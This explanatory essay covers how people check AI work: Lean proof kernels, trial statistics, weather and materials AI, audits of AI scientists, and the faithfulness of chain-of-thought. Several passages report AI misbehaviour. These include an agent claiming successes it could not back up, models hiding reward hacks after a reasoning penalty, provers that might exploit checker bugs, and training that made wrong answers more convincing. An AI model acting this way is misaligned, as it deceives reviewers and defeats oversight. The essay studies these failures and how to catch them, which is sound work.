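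The Lean proof was able to diverge from the written proof because Lean never compares the two. The AI uses the written proof as a guide, but it revises the Lean proof until Lean accepts it. If the written proof has a mistake, the AI has to depart from it to succeed. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is in general harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. Their result concerns the worst case, so it is no reason to doubt that a person can correctly read a single familiar definition like Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis.

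Torres notes that Alpöge avoided this trouble by publishing no written proof. There was also little room to dispute that his theorem was the one people wanted. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem, by contrast, is about a fluid pushed by an outside force. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that it seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. Checking the proof in Lean could not settle that dispute.

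### When the prover is more capable than the checker

A kernel compares expressions and never has to find a proof, so in principle its check is reliable no matter how much more capable the prover is. Interactive proofs have a similar guarantee, which holds whatever strategy the prover uses.

Actual kernels have bugs, though, and AI has become very good at finding them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding one in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, separately from the Collatz affair. A system that developers train to get proofs past Lean might one day find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove a hard theorem, and if the theorem is false, exploiting a bug is the only way to get a proof accepted. *Validating a Lean Proof* sensibly groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*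 also warns people who hope to use formal methods to keep superintelligent AI reasoning well that formal code can be sloppy too.

Claude could have cheated on the Riemann hypothesis only by writing a false proof that Lean's kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche all accepted. Two of these programs did accept the Collatz disproof, but only because one was out of date and the other, lean4lean, had copied the flaw. Alpöge's proof is now a fixed file, and Sutherland has published its digital fingerprint, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can run newer checkers on exactly the same proof. A cheat would therefore also have to get past checkers written after the proof was. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero", which seems right. Few long proofs by humans have had nearly this much scrutiny.

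Not every proof that passes the same checks deserves the same confidence. When an AI system writes thousands of lines of definitions as well as the proof, it may have made the theorem easier without anyone noticing, and checking the proof with more kernels won't reveal this. That remains possible for Axiom's classification of the finite simple groups until somebody reads the 5,600 lines of definitions. Very large proofs are also harder to check. De Moura says that one project already exceeds 50 million lines, that people are proposing libraries of more than a billion, and that the present way of running outside kernels won't cope with developments of that size. If the tools don't keep up, people will be tempted to run fewer checks on the largest proofs, where nobody is likely to notice a problem by reading.

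Even within the Riemann proof, mathematicians understand the five headline theorems better than the rest. The files contain around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and the kernels checked all those that the main results depend on. But many of them presumably concern objects that Claude defined for its own use, in code without comments. Mathematicians can be sure that such a lemma follows from the definitions without knowing what it means.

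## How empirical claims from AI are tested

Scientists have to test a claim about the world by experiment or observation, because it has no formal proof they can check, as a theorem can. If an AI system proposes that a certain drug lowers blood pressure, somebody has to give the drug to patients and measure their blood pressure, however much supporting text the system provides.

A trial of a blood pressure drug proposed by an AI system provides evidence about whether the drug works, but not proof. Blood pressure varies from day to day, so a useless drug will sometimes appear to work by chance. A trial also covers particular patients taking a particular dose for a few months, and other patients may respond differently. Because trials are expensive, scientists can test only a fraction of what an AI system proposes.

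### How many positive results are true

Suppose a system proposes 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true, and scientists test them all. The test detects 80% of the true hypotheses (its power) and wrongly passes 5% of the false ones (its false-positive rate). It passes 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and 495 of the 9,900 false ones, so only 80 of the 575 hypotheses that pass (14%) are true. If 10% of the proposed hypotheses had been true, the same test would have passed 800 true ones and 450 false ones, and 64% of those that passed would have been true.

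| Test | If 1% of proposals are true | If 10% are true |
|---|---|---|
| One test with a 5% false-positive rate | 80 of 575 (14%) | 800 of 1,250 (64%) |
| The same, then a second independent test of whatever passed | 64 of about 89 (72%) | 640 of about 663 (97%) |
| One test with a 0.1% false-positive rate | 80 of about 90 (89%) | 800 of 809 (99%) |

An AI system's usefulness to science depends on how good its proposals are and how strictly scientists test them. A developer who announces 80 confirmed discoveries reveals very little without also giving the number of proposals and the false-positive rate.

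The calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after a positive result = odds before × (power ÷ false-positive rate)

If 1% of proposals are true, the odds that a proposal is true are 1 to 99 before the test and 16 to 99 after a positive result, which is again a probability of 14%. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) stress in *Phantom Evidence* that the strength of the evidence depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Raising the power from 80% to 100% multiplies the final odds by only 1.25, whereas cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.1% multiplies them by 50.

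Ioannidis made this argument before modern AI, in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). He imagined testing 100,000 gene variants, about ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a variant that barely passes the test has about a 0.12% chance of being one of the ten. If researchers bend their analyses enough to turn 10% of the negative results into positive ones, the chance falls to 0.044%.

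An AI agent can produce a misleading positive result without anyone intending it. If it tries 20 independent analyses of a false hypothesis, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one comes out positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An agent might finish those analyses in an hour, while a person might need weeks. If the report mentions only the analysis that worked, a reader will take the false-positive rate to be 5%.

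Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but thought Ioannidis's proof was partly circular because his model doesn't allow any study to provide more than modest evidence. They have a point, because when a test only passes or fails hypotheses at the 5% level, a positive result can multiply the odds that a hypothesis is true by at most 20, and real data can provide much stronger evidence than that. But the lesson about weak tests still holds. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey in which only six of 166 reported links between genes and diseases had replicated consistently, though researchers had studied each link at least three times.

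The quality of AI proposals is harder to measure. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 26 language models proposed hypotheses about puzzles taken from recent preprints, and the preprints' authors supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The models hardly ever proposed that an expected effect would be absent. Human authors seldom did either (in 0.8% of papers), but in 90.6% of the cases where they did, none of the models did. The models were also poor at identifying the better ideas. Their ratings correlated with the experts' at no more than 0.35, partly because they rated almost everything as fairly good. Using these ratings to filter proposals would probably do little to raise the share that are true. But the experts' ratings are also opinions, and nobody has tested the hypotheses, so the study can't show whether that share is nearer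 to 1% or 10%.

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) shows how easily AI agents can produce plausible but conflicting hypotheses from one dataset. It argues that scientists should instead use agents to look for experiments that would prove a hypothesis wrong. Fewer false hypotheses would then reach the laboratory, and those that did would face a stricter test.

### Weather forecasts

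Weather forecasting avoids many of these difficulties. Weather services measure temperature, wind and pressure every day whether or not anyone is testing a model, so researchers can score every forecast, including the failures, within days and at almost no extra cost. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI system alongside its physics-based one since July 2025, so researchers can compare the two on the same days.

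Researchers have disagreed about AI forecasts of extreme heat. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that AI models underestimated how often temperatures would break records and by how much, and concluded that the models could not extrapolate beyond the weather in their training data. Each model they tested gave a single forecast and had been trained to minimise squared error.

If a town's record is 40 degrees and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 34 or 42, a forecast of 38 will be 4 degrees out either way, a squared error of 16. A forecast of 42 will be either exactly right or 8 degrees out, an average squared error of 32. Training a model to minimise squared error therefore favours 38, and the model never forecasts a record. If researchers then look only at the days when the record fell, another model that forecast 42 will seem perfect, because they have left out its false alarms.

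A fairer test uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together show how likely each outcome is. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based one on heat over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than anything in the physics-based ensemble. The figures were 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen, the two AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9–16%, but the corrected forecasts predicted records about 1.4 times as often as they happened, while the AI ensembles were close to calibrated.

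*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) went further by testing four AI ensembles on events that passed the old records by increasing margins. The AI systems beat the physics-based ensemble for heat and cold at almost every margin and lead time. Their advantage grew with the margin for heat but shrank for wind. The claim that AI models generally fail outside their training data therefore seems wrong, though both studies cover a single year.

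The second study also found that rankings of single-value forecasts could reverse when the researchers changed the dataset they treated as the truth. No instrument measures the weather everywhere, so global maps of "observed" weather come partly from a model that fills in the gaps. A weather centre's forecasts tend to score better against its own maps. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the models in its international comparison against maps from five centres, and Wessel and colleagues confirmed their own results with weather station readings.

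A model can also score well by producing unrealistic forecasts. In the comparison by McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues, which covers 122 ten-day forecasts for 2024, the China Meteorological Administration's AI model had the smallest temperature errors beyond day seven. It did this by smoothing away details too small to predict, so its maps looked more like an average of many possible days than like any real day. The project therefore plans to check whether forecasts are physically possible as well as accurate. Some AI models have forecast negative rainfall, an error that can be identified without waiting to observe the weather.

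A good result for one AI model doesn't mean that others will do as well. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the European Centre's AI ensemble with its physics-based one, before any statistical correction, and found the physics-based forecasts substantially better at every range it examined.

### The A-Lab's new materials

Working out what happened can be the hardest part of testing a claim in chemistry, whereas in weather forecasting people mostly agree on it. In November 2023, a team from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, described the A-Lab in *Nature*. AI chose recipes for compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products. The team reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of the 58 it tried.

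The A-Lab's software identified its products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays bounce off the regularly spaced atoms in a crystal and produce a pattern of peaks, and the analyst looks for a structure that would produce the same pattern. In 2024 Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues examined each product and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. Many of the automated fits were poor. The software also did not account for disorder. In the predicted compounds, each element had its own places in the crystal, but in real crystals two similar metals often share the same places at random. The ordered and disordered versions can have diffraction patterns that differ only in a few weak peaks. The critics thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew.

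Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. It did show that to some extent, since the robots had made the powders. The error was in the automated interpretation of the data, and more robots would only have produced more misidentified compounds. For such cases, Kamitani and Shirakawa advise running a negative control, which measures how often a procedure gives a convincing result when there is nothing to find. For the A-Lab, this could mean giving the software patterns from known disordered compounds and counting how many it classified as new.

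### Checking an AI scientist's claims one by one

Newer systems do their research on existing data and write up the results. Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released in 2025, takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code, far more than a user could go through. Each statement in its reports cites a paper or an analysis.

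Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three reports by the AI system Kosmos and asked scientists to check them without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited. A statement counted as supported if the scientists could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of statement | Supported |
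|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Claims about the literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Interpretations combining the two | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
| All | 81 of 102 (79.4%) |

Kosmos did worst on interpretations, which are usually what a scientist most wants from a report. Only 19 were tested, so its true accuracy on interpretations could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. The company also chose the reports and recruited the scientists. A reproducible analysis can still be wrong, since two people can get the same misleading result from the same data.

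*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025), an outside audit, applied a harder test to three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced about radiation biology. It checked whether genes picked at random would have done as well. The audit rejected the first hypothesis, that the activity of five DNA-repair genes before irradiation predicts how strongly cells respond afterwards. The data covered only four types of cell, the correlation was weak and in the wrong direction, and 76% of random five-gene sets had a correlation at least as strong.

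The second concerned two genes that might predict how breast cancer cells respond. OGT did no better than a typical gene, but CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with the response across 16 cell lines, and only 0.39% of random genes matched it. The third was a set of 12 genes for predicting whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. It ranked patients by risk better than 98% of random sets did, but the size of its effect was unremarkable. Nusrat and Nusrat count one success (CDO1), one uncertain result and one failure.

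The success is less certain than it looks, because 39 of 10,000 randomly drawn genes (0.39%) did at least as well as CDO1. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching thousands of genes for a high correlation, it was bound to find a gene that did about as well. If other evidence led Kosmos to CDO1 before it checked the correlation, the result is impressive. The audit can't distinguish between these two cases because it used the same data as Kosmos, but a test on new cell lines could.

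Other audits suggest that a finished paper is a poor guide to what an agent did. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none of these successes could be verified. Mo cites an evaluation that found favourable choices of test, test data leaking into training, misused measures and selective reporting in the work of two AI research systems. The evaluators needed the logs and code to detect these problems, which were easy to miss in the papers.

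*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) traced AI systems' claims back to their evidence. An audit with a fixed budget could not verify 42–59% of the records it examined from several existing systems, compared with 7% from XCIENTIST, a system designed to be audited. A longer search found support for most of the doubtful records, but 34 of the 172 doubtful records from the other systems did not match the evidence. A language model did most of this checking. People reviewed 20 of its judgements and kept 14, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

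### Pictures of a black hole

Sometimes scientists can't check the answer because no other instrument can observe the object. The Event Horizon Telescope, which produced the first image of a black hole's shadow in 2019, links radio telescopes around the world. Each pair of telescopes samples a small part of the information in the picture, and most of that information is never collected. Very different pictures fit the same data, so imaging software has to add assumptions, such as that brightness changes smoothly. The worry is that the ring in the image came from these assumptions.

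Doboszewski and Elder describe two safeguards the team used against this. First, the developers set up two of the three imaging methods using simulated data from artificial sources, including a ring, a crescent, a filled disk and a pair of blobs. Because they knew what each picture should look like, they could catch a method that turned a filled disk into a ring. Second, the team processed the real data with several independent pipelines and trusted only the features that appeared in all the results. The ring appeared with every method, but the bright spots on it moved when the method or settings changed, so the team treated them as artefacts.

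The result was less clear for Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. The team sorted its reconstructions into four groups, three with a ring and one without, and judged that the evidence strongly favoured a ring. All the pipelines also started from the same telescope data, so their agreement can't rule out a fault in that data.

Those programs did not use machine learning, but Doboszewski and Elder argue that scientists can come to trust opaque methods in the same way. They want varied training data, a running record of possible biases, and tests on cases that other methods have already explored. Beyond those cases, they would trust an opaque method only when independent methods agree with it. A search for asteroid trails in old Hubble images met these conditions fairly easily. Volunteers marked 1,488 trails, and a network trained on them found 2,487 more candidates.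 Scientists inspected the candidates and confirmed 1,701, without needing to know how the network recognised a trail.

PRIMO, a machine-learning method that has produced a black hole image twice as sharp as the original, is a harder case. It learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes and uses them to fill in detail finer than the telescopes can resolve, so the accuracy of that detail depends on the simulations. For Sagittarius A*, no single simulation passed all 11 observational tests, and a method trained on those simulations could reproduce their errors in a sharp image.

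### Passing a test for the wrong reason

A model can also do well on real data through shortcut learning, in which it relies on a clue that goes with the right answer in the test data but not necessarily elsewhere. For example, a hospital might scan 90% of its seriously ill patients on machine A and 90% of its healthier ones on machine B. A network that has learned only to tell the machines apart would classify about 90% of patients correctly in a test with equal numbers from both groups. A larger test at the same hospital would give the same result with more certainty. At a hospital with only one machine, the network would do no better than chance.

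Kamitani and Shirakawa compare such models to Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was reading his questioners' unconscious movements. Testers can expose a shortcut by removing the clue it relies on. For Hans, that meant having someone who didn't know the answers ask the questions.

Testing a model on data from a different source will often expose a shortcut even when nobody knows what clue the model is using. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that learned from about a million simulated galaxies to estimate how much matter a universe contains, to within about 10%, from a single galaxy. But a network trained on galaxies from one simulation program failed on galaxies from another, which tests on the first program's galaxies alone would not have revealed. The network may have learned quirks of the program, although its opacity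 makes this hard to confirm.

A poorly chosen measure can also hide a shortcut. Some researchers use brain scans to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at, and an image generator to fill in the details. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that the generator will make a realistic picture even if the scan contributes almost nothing. In their illustration, a genuine reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time and a spurious one 90% of the time, so realism multiplies the odds that a reconstruction is genuine by only 1.06. A better test is whether the reconstruction can be used to pick out the true picture from 100 candidates. If a genuine one succeeds 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, success multiplies the odds by 90.

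Even this test fails if it scores the model's output with the same measure used to produce it. A group that included Kamitani and Shirakawa reanalyzed images reconstructed from brain activity, checking whether each reconstruction was closer to the correct picture than to another one. It was about 75% of the time when the comparison used the same image features that had guided the reconstruction, but barely more often than chance when the comparison used an independent measure.

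### Correcting many predictions with a few measurements

When measurements are expensive, scientists may want to use a model's predictions in their place. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets them do so without assuming that the model is accurate. They measure a small random sample, find the model's average error on it, and subtract that error from the average prediction:

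estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(xⱼ) − yⱼ]

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a case, y is the true value, N is the number of cases with only a prediction, and n is the number of cases that scientists have also measured.

For example, a model might use satellite images to estimate the fraction of forest on each of 10,000 randomly chosen plots of land, and these estimates might average 0.30. Surveyors visit another 200 random plots and find that the model's estimates for those plots are too high by 0.04 on average. The corrected average is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26.

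The uncertainty comes from both samples:

standard error = √(variance of predictions/N + variance of errors/n)

If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the errors have one of 0.10, the standard error is √(0.0625/10,000 + 0.01/200) = 0.0075, which gives a 95% range of about 0.245 to 0.275. Someone who ignored the errors would report 0.295 to 0.305, a narrower range centered on the wrong value. Adding more predictions would narrow that range further without correcting its center.

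If the true values also have a standard deviation of 0.25, surveyors working without the model would need to visit about 1,100 plots to match this precision, so the model saves about 900 visits. A less accurate model saves fewer visits, and a poor enough one makes the estimate less precise. If the model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error would be 0.021, compared with 0.018 from averaging the 200 measurements alone. Later versions of the method avoid this loss of precision by giving less weight to uninformative predictions.

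The method works for any model, including one that relies on a shortcut, because the measured plots come from the region in question and show the average error there. A landowner can't use it to check whether the prediction for one plot is right. It also depends on choosing the measured plots at random. If surveyors visit only plots near roads, and the model's average error is different elsewhere, the corrected estimate will be off by about that difference.

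## Whether explanations and arguments help people judge answers

An explanation might help the landowner judge the satellite model's prediction for a single plot. If she learned that the model recognises forest by its dark green colour, and her plot was a field of dark green kale, she would have good reason to doubt the prediction. The main argument for asking AI systems for reasons is that they can expose a bad method before it does harm, and can show where a method that usually works will fail.

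*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which Google's model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so given 10 and 2 it returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", it got the range wrong only once in 30. The names "max" and "min" had evidently misled it. A programmer who knows this can tell which of Gemma's other answers to check, but could not tell that from an overall accuracy figure.

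The doctor in Queloz and Beckmann's example needs this kind of help too, since a model can score 95% on a test of diagnosis by relying heavily on shortcuts. She might ask whether the diagnosis would change if the medically important facts changed, or whether it fits the model's explanation of how the disease develops.

Researchers explained Gemma's mistake by editing the prompt and rerunning the model. Scientists usually just read the model's own explanation of its answer, which takes less work. This helps them only if the explanation describes what actually produced the answer and they can use it to tell right answers from wrong ones. Experiments have cast doubt on whether either condition holds.

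### Claude's account of its own arithmetic

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traced which internal features were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and how those features affected one another. Claude used parallel routes. One estimated the sum at about 92. Another worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

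When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic during training. If so, there was little reason to expect its explanation to match its method. Other language models have strange methods too. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three other models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by rotating these points, much as the small adding network did with angles.

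Claude's false account does no harm here, because anyone can check that 36 + 59 is 95. But someone who believed it would mispredict Claude's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, whereas a bad estimate of the sum's rough size could produce either 85 or 105.

When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched what was happening inside it. On a harder problem, which required the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they added a hint that the final answer was 4, Claude worked backwards from it. Its next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it gave the cosine as 0.8. A reader who checked that 0.8 × 5 = 4 would have found no error.

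### Planted hints

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out criteria for judging whether a chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, is faithful. Each step should matter to the answer, the answer should depend only on those steps, and the reasoning should include every important cause of the answer. They also want the steps to be logically sound, though they admit that a model could faithfully report bad reasoning.

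One of their examples is a right triangle whose two shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm, so the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm. A model may write that the third side is 16 cm and then, without comment, add 13 cm to the other two and get the right perimeter. The 13 must have come from a calculation that the model didn't write down. This kind of unfaithfulness is easy to notice because the steps contradict each other, but a coherent chain of thought can be just as unfaithful without any sign of it in the text.

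To catch such cases, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to one of the options, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would refer to it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought referred to it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so length is not a sign of faithfulness.

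*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds, making 41,832 runs in total. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on model family and training method than on size. So a scientist can't assume that one model's rate is a guide to another's. The text she reads also matters, because a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers they gave the user.

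These rates are rough. Young had earlier classified the same 10,276 changed answers in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness. A model may not mention a hint but still report other steps that contributed to its answer.

The test also uses questions that a model can answer without writing much down. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes evidence that the written steps affect the answer more on problems that need more computation, and in models trained specifically to reason. This makes sense because a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The chain of thought for a hard derivation is therefore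 probably a better record of the work than these percentages suggest, though it could still leave out whatever made the model favour one conclusion from the start.

Many researchers still rely on a model's written reasoning. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought, the latest from June 2025. In 217 of them, a central claim depended on the written reasoning being faithful. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI, where a mistake could hurt someone.

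### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers can make a model's reasoning less faithful by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a reward-hacking penalty to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks it used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

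If the model had used 100 hacks in a batch of work at the start of training, it would have left about 11 unmentioned. If the number of hacks then rose by 26%, it would have used 126 in a similar batch at the end and left about 46 unmentioned, roughly four times as many. A developer who counted only the hacks the model mentioned would have seen them fall from about 89 to about 80 and thought that hacking was declining.

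The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the change. Even at the end of the penalised run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. Reading its reasoning was therefore still worthwhile, but mainly for catching the shortcuts it mentioned. If the model mentioned no shortcut, this was weaker evidence than before that it hadn't taken one. A scientist who uses a commercial model usually can't tell whether its developer has made a similar mistake.

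### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Scientists often train a network to predict something, ask which features it relies on, and treat the result as a discovery about nature. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that this conclusion doesn't follow, however accurate the network is and however faithful the explanation.

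They write f for the way a natural phenomenon turns causes into outcomes, h for the model and g for the explanation of the model. Scientists test whether the model is reliable by comparing the outputs of h with those of f, and whether the explanation is faithful by comparing g with h. Neither test measures how f produces its outcomes, so better results on both can't show that h and f work in the same way. For example, even if Claude gave the same answer as a schoolchild to every sum, a perfect description of Claude's method would still be a poor description of the child's.

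The mistake is easy to make with real data. Afroogh and colleagues point out that explanation methods often highlight "suppressor variables", which are unrelated to the thing a model predicts but still help the model predict it. For example, suppose one camera measures the light of a star plus the glow of the sky, and a second camera measures only the glow. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first:

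star = (star + glow) − glow

Suppose one camera measures the light from a star plus the background sky, and a second measures the sky alone. If the readings are 70 and 20, the star's brightness is 50. A faithful explanation of a model that predicts this brightness would show that the model relies heavily on the second camera, and that a higher reading there lowers the prediction. An astronomer who took this as a fact about the universe would wrongly conclude that a brighter sky makes stars dimmer.

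A reliabilist might reply that an accurate prediction can be justified whether or not the model works as nature does. Oh and Jin agree, but they argue that the further claim that some feature of the model is part of the mechanism in nature needs support from established theory, from systems whose workings are already known or from an experiment. They accept that a faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis, as long as scientists have outside support of this kind for taking it seriously. The mathematicians who studied knots used a network in this way.

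Reliability and faithfulness may make some mechanisms more probable, though Oh and Jin are right that they don't guarantee anything about mechanism. A network that predicts well across very different conditions, including experiments that change one cause at a time, is less likely to depend on a coincidence. How much less likely depends on what else could have produced the same success, and scientists have to learn that from a source other than the network.

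### Over-reliance and persuasion

Explanations could still help people decide when to believe an AI system, even if they revealed nothing about nature, but the evidence Afroogh and colleagues report is discouraging. In studies of language models, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. In another study, people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones.

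They also cite an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI model along with explanations, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points. It sounds as if the explanations did the damage, but Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, who published the experiment in 2023, also tested the predictions without explanations:

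| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard AI predictions | +2.9 |
| Standard AI predictions with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased AI predictions | −11.3 |
| Biased AI predictions with explanations | −9.1 |

The biased predictions caused the harm. The explanations were pictures showing which parts of an X-ray the model relied on, and they should have revealed the bias. Adding them made a difference of only about two points, which was small enough to be due to chance, so the explanations offered little or no protection.

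Some explanations do help people judge answers. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI, and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check. Anyone can follow a route drawn through a maze and see whether it hits a wall, but a heat map over an X-ray still leaves the clinician to work out whether the diagnosis is right. This suggests that explanations help mainly by letting people check the answer. How convincing an explanation sounds may matter very little, and sounding convincing may even make things worse.

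Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that training can make wrong answers more convincing. Developers commonly train language models by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Wen and colleagues trained models on reading comprehension and programming in a similar way, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The training made people more likely to approve the models' answers but didn't make the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18 in programming. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people ran.

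Suppose a model is right half the time, and a reviewer approves 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Two-thirds of the approved answers are then right. If the reviewer starts approving 64% of the wrong answers, the share of approved answers that are right falls to 56%, even though the model is just as accurate as before and the reviewer approves more of its answers.

Those models are now old, and nobody in the study asked them to mislead anyone. The same thing could happen whenever the people who reward a model can't reliably tell whether it is right. Scientists who train a model on expert ratings of its hypotheses should expect the same problem to some degree.

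### Debate between two AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using one AI system to expose the errors of another. Two systems take turns arguing for opposing answers. A judge, who may know much less than either system, decides which made the better case, and training rewards the winner. If one system makes a false claim, the other can win by pointing to the step that fails, and the judge needs to assess only that step. The idea is related to interactive proofs, but its judge can make mistakes.

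In an early demonstration, a program acted as the judge and had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two systems that could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels to support different digits.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates in ordinary language in 2024. The debaters were language models that had read a short story, and the judges had to answer questions about it without reading it. The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

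| Help for the judge | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. But in Wen and colleagues' study, where nobody argued against the models, the models' increased persuasiveness made people worse judges.

The judges' main disadvantage in these debates was a lack of information. A single genuine quotation, which anyone could understand, could settle a question about the story. A scientist who judges an AI system's argument may have all the information and still be unable to follow it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried both kinds of task later in 2024, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate always worked better than a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Compared with letting the judge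 answer alone, however, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had information the judge lacked. The results were mixed on mathematics, programming and logic.

Debate may work better on disputed facts. Salman Rahman and colleagues found in 2025 that people were up to about 10 percentage points more accurate at judging controversial claims about COVID-19 and climate change after an AI debate than after hearing from one AI adviser. The benefit was smaller for people who started out sceptical of the mainstream view.

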